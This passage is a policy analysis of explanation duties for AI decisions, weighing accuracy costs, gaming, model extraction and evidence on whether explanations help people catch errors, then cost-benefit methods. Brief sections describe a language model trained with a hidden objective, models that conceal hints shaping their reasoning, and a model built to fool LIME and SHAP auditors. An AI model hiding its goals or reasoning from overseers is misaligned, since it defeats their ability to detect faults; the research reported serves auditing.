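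Article 86 of the AI Act is much less strict, since it requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, an official can comply by saying that a model summarised the file and that she refused the claim because of undeclared income. According to CERRE, the Court of Justice has gone further and excluded opaque machine learning from certain uses that seriously affect individual rights, because the people using it couldn't understand why it produced a particular result. CERRE warns that this could make systems for detecting fraud and other crimes less effective.

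A mandate can be written so that it doesn't ban opaque models outright. Rudin suggests forbidding an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Under either rule, a hospital could keep using an opaque model to read scans if no interpretable model performed as well.

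It is difficult to decide what counts as equal performance. On the FICO data, a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy would be indistinguishable from noise, and a lender might need tens of thousands of test loans to detect it reliably. Yet for a lender with 400,000 applications a year, that difference is worth €4 million at €2,000 a mistake. The reporting rule seems easier to apply because it would produce the evidence without requiring a regulator to decide which system is better.

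### Money laundering

Beaudouin and colleagues use money laundering to show how much a society could lose by insisting on explainable models. They cite estimates that criminal transfers make up 1–2% of the world's GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of that money. They also cite a 2018 report by the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, which gives explainability as one reason banks hadn't introduced AI that would detect more of these transfers.

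Banks have traditionally looked for money laundering with written rules, such as flagging several cash deposits just below the reporting limit. When a rule flags a customer, the investigator knows where to start. CERRE points out that a bank officer needs to understand why a customer was classed as high-risk before reporting them to the police. A machine-learning model might detect an unusual combination of amounts, dates and recipients that no rule covers, but an investigator who sees only a high score has little to put in a report.

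The bank also has an incentive to choose the weaker system. It may face a fine if it can't justify its methods to a supervisor, while most of the benefit of catching more criminals goes to other people.

Even a small improvement in detection could yield a large gain because criminals transfer so much money. In a world economy of about $110 trillion, criminal transfers would total $1.1 trillion to $2.2 trillion a year. If better detection raised the share seized by a tenth of a percentage point, the authorities would seize another $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion a year.

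Seized money is a transfer from criminals to the state or their victims, so the amount seized doesn't measure the social benefit. Society gains mainly because some crime becomes unprofitable. If each seized dollar prevented 50 cents' worth of harm (an invented figure), the benefit would be $0.55 billion to $1.1 billion a year. Better alerts produce this benefit only if banks report them and the police act in time.

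Banks may be able to get the benefits of both opaque and explainable systems. An opaque model could select customers for investigation, and an investigator could then look for evidence that can be understood without the model, such as invoices for goods that never existed. The bank would have to explain its report to the police, but not every detail of the alert. If investigators needed an extra half-hour for each of 10,000 alerts because the scores came with so little explanation, the extra time would cost €160,000 at €32 an hour. For a large bank, better detection is probably worth that cost.

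The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include banks' own checks for money laundering, so Articles 13 and 86 probably wouldn't prevent this. Supervisors' expectations matter more, and supervisors could accept it without any change to the Act.

### Gaming and leaks

An explanation can also make a model less accurate, because people change their behaviour once they know the rules. Sometimes the explanation is meant to change behaviour, as when a loan applicant pays off debt to get a higher score and becomes a safer borrower. But an applicant can get the same score by moving the debt into her brother's name for a month, which leaves her as risky as before.

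Rudin argues that if people can game a system, its designers probably measured the wrong thing. This is a fair criticism of a credit score that ignores hidden debts, but it doesn't apply to fraud detection. A thief who learns that a card company checks purchases above €200 will spend €190, and there is no honest change in behaviour that the rule could encourage instead. If a filter stops 8,000 frauds a year worth €500 each, and publishing its rules lets a tenth of them through, the loss is €400,000 a year.

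Designers can avoid information that is easy to manipulate, and in the Danish study this would have reduced accuracy only slightly. When Danish universities rank applicants, they leave out the order in which each applicant lists her preferred courses, so that nobody can improve her ranking by misstating it. Nielsen and colleagues found that the best model with access to everything, including those preferences and family background, ranked 70.5% of pairs correctly, less than one percentage point more than the 69.6% for the best model that used grades.

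Designers can also plan for gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a field experiment in Kenya in which people could earn money by changing how they used their phones. Decision rules that anticipated this manipulation performed better than standard ones.

Explanations can also reveal a company's model to competitors. The bank's points table contains four unknown numbers: the starting score and the points for job tenure, debt and missed payments. Someone who sees only total scores needs four suitably different applications to work them out. If the bank itemises the points, one application is enough. With 518 variables, it would take 519 applications using total scores, but still only one using itemised points. Milli and colleagues (2019) found that a similar approach works on neural networks. By using explanations that showed how sensitive the output was to each input, they copied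 a model with orders of magnitude fewer queries than they would have needed with predictions alone.

How much an explanation reveals depends heavily on its form. A notice that gives reasons such as "debt" and "short time in job", as Regulation B requires, reveals far less than an itemised score, but is also less useful to the applicant.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) showed that some explanations leak personal data by helping an outsider work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a model was trained only on patients at an HIV clinic, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Sensitivity-based explanations leaked significant information, while methods that vary the inputs and measure how the output changes were more resistant.

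Explaining decisions by example exposes personal data most directly. A lender using the model by Miftachov and colleagues could justify a refusal by showing the applicant the twelve earlier borrowers who counted most in the decision, but this would reveal their credit files to her. Even without names, someone with an unusual job in a small town might be recognisable. Showing the files only to a regulator would protect those borrowers, but the applicant would then have to rely on the regulator to check the comparison for her.

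## Whether explanations lead to errors being caught

A rule that makes some models less accurate could still be worth having if explanations lead people to catch enough of their mistakes. Supporters of explanation duties usually give this as the main safety benefit. A nurse or loan officer might notice a wrong output before acting on it, a refused applicant might contest the decision, and a developer or auditor might find a fault in the system. The evidence differs considerably across these three cases.

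### Operators deciding with AI advice

People who use AI advice can accept it when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (wrongful override). An explanation that only makes a nurse trust the system more will reduce wrongful overrides but increase overreliance. Since most systems are right most of the time, her average accuracy may rise even though she catches fewer of the system's errors.

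Most experiments report only average accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles about classification tasks. In the main comparison, which covered 7,706 participants, adding explanations to an AI system's predictions improved people's performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.16. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, that is an improvement of 0.9 percentage points.

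Even this estimate may be too high, because the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. AI predictions with explanations beat no help by 0.52, so most of the benefit came from the predictions. No type of explanation did clearly better than the others.

Results from studies of clinicians are similarly mixed. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions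 and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain. In the study, 76 dermatologists tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their average accuracy was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. But they had already seen the images when they received the explanations, so practice may account for some of the 2.8-point gain. Twenty of the 76 did worse with explanations.

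To learn whether people catch more errors, researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong advice. A preregistered experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) did this with 308 American adults. Each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot, which was wrong half the time. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer:

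| The chatbot gave | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An answer and an explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| An answer and links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations cut wrongful overrides from 32.8% to 21.8% and raised overreliance from 78.2% to 82.8%.

A hospital might not want that trade. Suppose, as before, that a triage tool scores 73,000 patients a year, gets 1,000 of them dangerously wrong, and nurses catch 400 of those mistakes unaided. Suppose they also overrule 5% of the correct scores, or 3,600. If explanations changed their behaviour in the same proportions as in the chatbot experiment, wrongful overrides would fall by about 1,200 and the nurses would miss about 84 more dangerous mistakes. They would be right more often overall. But if a missed case does more than about 14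 times as much harm as a wrongful override, the explanations would do more harm than good. (Nurses may not behave like people answering trivia questions, of course.)

People can also treat extra detail as proof. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants assessed used-car prices with an AI system that combined photographs and specifications. Some also saw the separate verdict from each source. When the two verdicts agreed, these participants followed the advice more than the others did, although the researchers had set the system to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Seeing the verdicts disagree had no effect.

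Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, on three datasets, explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not improve the joint performance of people and AI.

### The biased X-ray model

The best-known medical test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which randomly assigned 457 American clinicians to see AI advice with or without explanations. The clinicians judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

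| Advice | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Explanations seemed to recover 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models, but the uncertainty range ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. A useful benefit is therefore possible, but the study doesn't establish one.

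The explanations were heatmaps of the parts of each X-ray that most influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, a sign of age. Many clinicians still followed the models' advice, even though the heatmaps showed the fault. Jabbour argues that to catch it, a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model.

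Overreliance on AI can be severe even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. Effective explanations could therefore help readers catch many errors.

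### Human review can make decisions worse

Laws that require an explanation often require human review too, on the assumption that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that human-AI combinations performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them improved performance where people alone outperformed the AI, and reduced it where the AI alone outperformed people. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep updating as studies appear, now puts the average shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations.

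Given these averages, an analyst can't assume that a reviewer with an explanation will correct more of a good system's decisions than she spoils. The averages don't mean that hospitals should do without AI or without doctors, because a person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the design of the experiments partly explains the poor results of human-AI combinations. They recoded the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had summarised and found that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. Among studies with explanations, combinations without this feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Combinations with feedback did 0.30 better, though the range, −0.18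 to 0.48, includes zero.

None of the studies randomly varied feedback, so something else about those ten could be responsible. But feedback is still a plausible cause, because a person who reads explanations and then learns the outcomes can work out which explanations accompany mistakes. Radiologists get some of this feedback from biopsies, while loan officers get much less, especially about the people they refuse.

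### When checking is cheap

Explanations reduce overreliance on AI in some experiments, and the explanations that do so all seem to save people effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose the true exit from a maze, with suggestions from an AI system that was wrong a fifth of the time. In some conditions the system also showed its route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

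Drawing the route made no difference on small mazes, because people could easily solve them themselves, but on the largest mazes it reduced overreliance. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, since following the description took about as much work as solving the maze. When the system coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Paying participants 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance.

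An explanation helps when a wrong answer leaves a visible flaw in it and finding the flaw is easier than redoing the task. Explanations of real decisions rarely expose errors that clearly. The heatmaps in the X-ray study showed clinicians which parts of the image influenced the model's output, but the clinicians still had to make the diagnosis. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld, that explanations rarely improve the joint performance of people and AI because they don't let people verify the answer. The paper proposes adding suitable information from outside the model.

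In the chatbot experiment, links raised the share of right answers by ten percentage points when the chatbot was wrong. People who clicked on a link did better than those who didn't (37.0% against 24.2%), but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked. Some of the wrong explanations were inconsistent. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with population figures that put the share at about half. With inconsistent explanations, 30.3% of participants found the right answer, compared with 16.7% when the wrong explanation was consistent.

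Citations are much less useful for catching errors when they seem to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answers with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected 110 mistakes while abandoning 23 right answers. When the physician had been right and the AI wrong, physicians who judged that no citation supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the study did not assign citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

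Expertise and a real stake in the result probably help people catch errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of overreliance in nine studies of explanations and no such evidence in four others. All four used experts on tasks close to their work, while most of the nine used online workers with little stake in the result. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment on skin diagnosis in which explanations misled lay people more than experienced physicians. But Jabbour's clinicians and Dratsch's radiologists were also experts, so expertise offers only partial protection.

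Some evidence for lay people points in the other direction. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, found that seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction led some readers who had also been wrong at first to the right answer. The poor reasoning in the explanation may have prompted them to reconsider.

General warnings may lead people to reject correct advice as well as errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a 400-person randomised trial of three measures: a standing disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that only implied an answer. Each reduced overreliance in some settings, but they generally didn't make people better at relying on the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. If a hospital added such a disclaimer, its nurses could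 overrule more correct scores.

### People who contest a decision

A refused applicant is better placed than the nurse to spot an error, because the applicant can recognise a wrong salary in a notice at once. How many decisions are changed as a result depends on how many applicants read the notice, complain and win.

In credit, the best evidence is about factual errors in credit reports. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 Americans reviewed their reports. About 26% found and disputed a mistake that might matter to a lender, and 21% had a report changed, so roughly four in five of those who disputed a mistake succeeded at least in part. About 13% saw a credit score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. The participants had volunteered and had expert help, so other consumers may catch fewer errors.

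Without that help, far fewer people act. American health insurers generally have to give a reason when they refuse to pay. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients with plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023 and won 44% of those appeals. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests to approve treatment in advance and won 81.7% of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed under 0.5% of the marketplace refusals and nearly 10% of the Medicare Advantage ones. Much of the gap may exist because doctors often handle the Medicare Advantage appeals and the patient is still waiting for treatment.

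Neither figure covers only automated decisions, and neither shows how much the reasons helped, since some people would have appealed without them. People with a real mistake in their file are more likely than others to appeal and to win, so the share of mistakes that are corrected is probably higher than the share of refusals that are overturned.

This route has failed badly in welfare cases. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused claimants of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations made without human judgement and found 93% of them wrong. Claimants could appeal, but many notices went to online accounts that people had stopped using, and the questionnaires didn't tell them why the agency suspected them.

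One successful challenge can help many people. In Arkansas, disabled people sued after an algorithm cut their hours of home care. The lawsuit forced a close examination of the algorithm, which revealed that it handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and had miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people. An analysis that counted only the claimants who won would leave out most of those people.

Evidence from platform work mostly concerns whether workers can get reasons at all. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain automated decisions to drivers, including some whose accounts it had closed for alleged fraud. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to give written reasons when they suspend or close an account and to answer a request for review within two weeks. If authorities collect the number of requests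 and reversals, there will soon be data on how often reviews overturn decisions.

A lender could measure the effect of explanations much sooner. It could send half of its refused applicants the main reasons and the other half those reasons plus the figures it used, then compare how many refusals it reversed in each group. This would test the most uncertain step in the ministry's calculation and cost little more than the letters.

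### Developers and auditors

Some of the clearest successes come from specialists looking for faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that a research team built from a large hospital database to predict deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor, so the prediction could fail if a hospital changed how it arranged such visits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, DeGrave and colleagues used explanation methods on models that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They found that the models relied partly on text markers and other features outside the lungs, and did much worse on images from other hospitals.

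Published successes don't show how many faults the methods miss. To find out, researchers plant a fault and see who finds it.

In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a model to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, so the model learned to use snow as a cue. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 12 of the 27 mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the model. After seeing which parts of each picture had influenced the predictions, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the model.

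Less obvious faults are harder to catch with explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested several explanation methods on image models with different planted bugs. The methods could show that a model relied on the background, but not reliably that some of its training pictures had the wrong labels. In a test, 54 people failed to identify faulty models from the explanations and mostly judged the models by their predictions. A follow-up in 2022 found the methods ineffective when the tester didn't already know which false cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur.

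In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could inspect the model's internals and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. The successful teams combined methods that trace what happens inside a model with searches of the training data and ordinary questioning, so their success can't be attributed to explanation methods alone. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result supports giving regulators access to systems and not just documents about them.

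An auditor also needs to find a fault only once to help everyone it affects. If a fault causes a lender to wrongly refuse 1% of its 400,000 annual applicants, finding it helps 4,000 people a year, including those who would never have read a notice.

### Explanations that don't match the model

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what the model did. An unfaithful explanation can't reliably reveal the model's errors, however clear it is.

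A simple way to test an explanation method is to scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018 Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned values in image models with random ones and produced the explanatory heatmaps again. Some popular methods gave nearly the same heatmaps as before, so those heatmaps could hardly have described what the models had learned. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which looks convincing to a person who expects the model to use objects.

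A dishonest developer can also fool some explanation methods. Two of the most widely used, LIME and SHAP, test a model on altered copies of a person's record, many of which don't resemble real records. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone when it received a real record, and from a harmless factor when it received an artificial one. The explanations then often named the harmless factor instead of race. A lender that wanted to hide discrimination from auditors could do the same.

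Language models can give a different kind of explanation by writing out their reasoning before or alongside an answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early tests in which models were swayed by such hints without mentioning them. Later models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful, at least for hints about which answer the user preferred.

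Explanations that are more faithful can still leave a lot out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which models disclosed using some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. If an irrelevant remark in the file swayed a model in 1,000 benefit decisions, at that rate the model would disclose it in 250. An official who read every explanation and noticed half of those disclosures would catch 125 of the 1,000 cases.

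Which text the official sees also matters. Many models now write private working notes before the answer shown to the user, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that the notes mention misleading hints that the answer omits. An explanation based only on the answer would miss these hints, so an auditor would want the notes as well.

Faithful explanations don't always lead to errors being caught. The heatmaps of the biased X-ray models seem to have been faithful, since they highlighted signs of age, but clinicians still missed the problem. Some explanations are useful even when they are unfaithful. A notice that lists the salary on file lets an applicant correct it even if the bank has misjudged how much it affected the decision. Unfaithful explanations therefore hinder affected people less than auditors, as long as notices include the facts and not only the reasons.

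### Figures an analyst could use

These ranges are rough, and they come from settings that differ a good deal:

| Who might catch the error | Low estimate | High estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with an ordinary explanation | 5 points fewer errors caught | 7 points more | Chatbot experiment; upper limit of the X-ray study |
| Operator with an explanation that is easy to check | 10 points more | Nearly all errors caught | Links to accurate sources; mazes with the fault marked |
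| Affected person who gets reasons | Under 0.5% of refusals reversed | About 10% | American health insurance appeals |
| Developer or auditor, visible fault | No good estimate | 48 points more people notice it | Wolves and huskies |
| Developer or auditor, unfamiliar fault | About zero | No good estimate | Follow-up tests of planted faults |

With an ordinary explanation from the triage tool, nurses would catch between 50 fewer and 70 more of every 1,000 dangerous mistakes. An analyst should probably use a central estimate close to zero for this change unless the provider has tested whether its explanations help nurses catch planted errors.

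The ministry assumed that explanations with the bank's figures would lead lenders to correct 500 of 3,000 mistaken refusals, or about 17%. If lenders instead reversed mistaken refusals at the higher insurance rate, they would correct about 300. At €2,000 each, these corrections would be worth €0.6 million, slightly more than the €0.5 million cost. At the lower insurance rate, lenders would correct 15 or fewer, worth at most €30,000.

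## How to set a requirement when the benefits have no price

The ministry's rule has benefits of €0.6 million, barely more than its costs of €0.5 million, and that assumes each corrected refusal is worth €2,000. At €1,600, the costs would exceed the benefits. The benefit estimate also leaves out an applicant's interest in knowing why a bank turned her down. Governments have standard methods for pricing benefits that nobody buys or sells, and some guidance on what to do when those methods fail.

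### Putting a price on a benefit

Economists usually value a benefit by what the people who receive it would give up to get it, known as their willingness to pay. This measure fits the test behind net benefit. EPA, the American environmental regulator, tells its analysts that a policy passes this test if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. If 300 borrowers would together pay €600,000 to have their refusals corrected, and the explanations cost lenders €500,000, the borrowers could in theory cover the lenders' costs and still be better off. The policy passes even if the borrowers never pay the lenders.

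When a benefit has no market price, analysts infer its value from people's choices. The best-known result is the value of a statistical life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not what a particular person's life is worth. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk of dying this year by one in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $14.2 million. Most of the evidence comes from wages. If workers in a dangerous job face an extra annual risk of death of one in 10,000 and earn $1,420 more than similar workers in safe jobs, they too are accepting risk at a rate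 of $14.2 million per expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) used recent empirical studies to set a figure of $9.1 million for 2012. Using the same method, the department has since raised the figure by 56% to allow for higher prices and real incomes.

Officials still disagree about whether the value of a statistical life should depend on whose life is at risk. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the value for children. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach.

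The figure can be used to value explanations from a triage tool. If they prevented one death every 20 years at an American hospital, the benefit would be $710,000 a year. The figure doesn't help to value an explanation for a refused loan, and there is no obvious equivalent of the wage studies for that purpose, because people rarely choose between employers or lenders by how well they explain their decisions.

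An analyst could instead run a survey that asks people to choose between two imaginary lenders, one of which charges slightly more but explains its refusals. Someone who would pay an extra 0.1 percentage points on a €10,000 loan values the explanation at about €10 a year. But most respondents won't expect to be refused, and the people most likely to be refused tend to have the least money to pay for an explanation. Such surveys are also hard to run. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, notes that academics have little incentive to do this kind of applied research. She also wants the government to make it much easier to get surveys approved under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the law that requires agencies to estimate how long a credit notice takes.

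Adding up avoided losses is usually easier. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses a woman a loan, so she can't repair her car and misses work worth €1,500 before she finds another lender. She also spends ten hours on new applications, at €20 an hour, and the bank loses €300 in profit. The total is €2,000. If a colleague worked her shifts, part of the €1,500 is a transfer to the colleague, and the social loss is smaller. The method also leaves out worry, humiliation and other harms that don't cost her money.

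Analysts then discount later benefits and costs, because people generally prefer to have money sooner. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ, where *r* is the discount rate. Discounting matters for documentation duties because most of their costs come at the start. Suppose a duty costs €1 million now and brings benefits of €130,000 a year for ten years. The present value of the benefits is €1.17 million at a rate of 2%, €1.11 million at 3% and €0.91 million at 7%, so they exceed the cost at the two lower rates but not at 7%.

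### Official guidance on unpriced benefits

American agencies follow Circular A-4, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 version, analysts should express benefits in money where they can, give quantities where they can't, and describe the rest in words. If unquantified effects are likely to be important, analysts should calculate how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's costs exceeded its total benefits. The circular recommends discount rates of 3% and 7%.

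The Biden administration replaced the earlier Circular A-4 in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the new version set a default discount rate of 2%, recommended a global view of costs and benefits, and let analysts give extra weight to gains for poorer people. The economist Donald Kenkel found many of the draft's revisions useful, but objected that its treatment of benefits without a price departed from standard practice.

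The new circular lasted just over a year. The White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) required OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, so the 2003 version applies again. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, called this "the right thing to do" (E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*). In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also brought back the 1992 version of a companion circular on federal spending.

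The change of version may matter less than whether agencies follow either version. Robinson notes that the analyses of many major American rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some give no figures for benefits. She can't say how much of this is due to missing data or lack of time, and how much to officials' fear of undermining a policy their bosses want.

The European Commission's Better Regulation guidelines are broadly similar. Officials should quantify effects where possible and proportionate, and describe the rest. Where important effects have no price, officials can compare options by scoring each on several criteria, much as Beaudouin and colleagues proposed for explanations.

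The Commission described the AI Act's benefits only in words, but it could easily have added a break-even figure. If a wrongful refusal does €2,000 of harm, the Act would have to prevent 250,000 of them a year, or an equivalent amount of other harm, to cover the highest cost estimate of €500 million. The duty to supply information looks much easier to justify. It costs €3,627 per system, and each system's instructions would cover that cost if they led to two fewer wrongful refusals a year, assuming the provider didn't have to redesign anything.

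British guidance gives unpriced benefits a more formal role. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, which departments should also use for regulatory impact assessments, defines value for money as a balanced judgement that includes costs and benefits that can't be priced. Ranking options by their priced benefits is only the first step. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, a benefit-cost ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value. Analysts should also calculate switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being worthwhile; the break-even figure is a switching value for the benefit.

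Where the main benefit can't be priced, the HM Treasury guidance allows cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the cost of different ways to achieve the same outcome. Suppose a phone company's customers want explanations. Staff could write each one by hand for €60, and 90% of customers would understand it. Software could produce each one for €35, but only half of customers would understand it. The right measure is the cost per customer who understands, which is €67 for staff and €70 for software, even though software costs much less per explanation. This comparison can't show whether it is worth paying €67 for a customer to understand.

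### Caps that count only costs

Executive Order 14192 also requires an American agency that issues a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and to offset the new rule's costs with savings from repealing old ones. President Trump required two repeals in his first term, according to DLA Piper (2025). Each agency also gets a yearly limit on the total cost its new rules may add, and this limit can be negative.

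Benefits don't count towards these limits. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) gives the example of a safety rule that reduces medical bills. Agencies can't use those savings to offset the rule's cost if they have traditionally recorded such savings as a benefit. They must also discount all costs and savings at 7%.

Suppose an explanation duty costs $10 million a year and brings $50 million in benefits. The agency repeals ten other rules that together also cost $10 million. If those rules brought $15 million in benefits, the public gains $35 million overall, but if they brought $60 million, it loses $10 million. Both exchanges count the same under the cap because the costs cancel out in each.

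An older order, issued in 1993 and still in force, should prevent the worse exchange. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to keep assessing benefits as well as costs, including when they repeal rules, so every repeal needs its own justification. This protects benefits with a dollar value fairly well, but it gives less protection to benefits described only in words, because an official can more easily decide that a paragraph about dignity doesn't outweigh $10 million.

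There are reasonable arguments for a cap on costs. It gives agencies a reason to revisit old rules, which they rarely do unprompted, and it makes them choose the new rules that achieve the most per dollar. If an agency may add only $10 million of costs, one rule that costs $10 million and brings $50 million in benefits is a worse choice than ten that cost $1 million and bring $8 million each. The ratio of benefits to costs is a poor guide without a cap but a good one under it. However, agencies can't calculate that ratio for a duty whose benefits have no price, so they will tend to choose other rules instead.

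An agency can also earn credit by repealing an explanation duty, because removing disclosure or record-keeping requirements can count as savings. For the model cards in HTI-1, the credit would come from avoiding $6.8 million to $58.4 million a year in upkeep. The agency would not have to subtract the value of better sepsis detection, which officials had once put at up to $3 billion over ten years. The caps apply only to federal agencies, so they don't affect the laws in Colorado and California. Nor can an agency repeal a duty that Congress has written into statute, such as the duty to give reasons for refusing credit.

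### A worked break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, the analyst works out how large an unpriced benefit has to be to cover the costs, then considers whether it is plausibly that large. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) presents the method, with an example adapted from Sunstein, as one way to help officials combine numbers with effects they can only describe.

The US Department of Justice used break-even analysis in 2010 for rules on accessible toilets, whose costs exceeded the benefits that could be priced. It calculated how much wheelchair users would have to value the extra safety, independence and freedom from humiliation for the benefits to match the costs. The answer was about 5 cents a visit for one requirement and about $2.20 for another. Few people would value avoiding humiliation at less than 5 cents, even though nobody knew its true value.

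For an explanation duty, the least certain number is often the share of errors that explanations help people catch. The table gives illustrative values for one lender over one year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Decisions | 10,000 |
| *e* | Share of decisions that are wrong and would stay wrong without explanations | 5% |
| *a* | Errors added by switching to a weaker model | 0 or 0.5 percentage points |
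| *d* | Share of errors caught through explanation | To be found |
| *H* | Harm from each error | €2,000 |
| *f* | Share of correct decisions that people wrongly overturn because of explanations | 0 or 1% |
| *K* | Harm from each wrongful override | €2,000 |
| *s* | Share of decisions explained | 10% |
| *v* | Cost of each explanation | €10 |
| *F* | Fixed cost | €20,000 |

The annual net benefit is

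*N*[(*e* + *a*)*dH* − *aH* − (1 − *e* − *a*)*fK* − *sv*] − *F*

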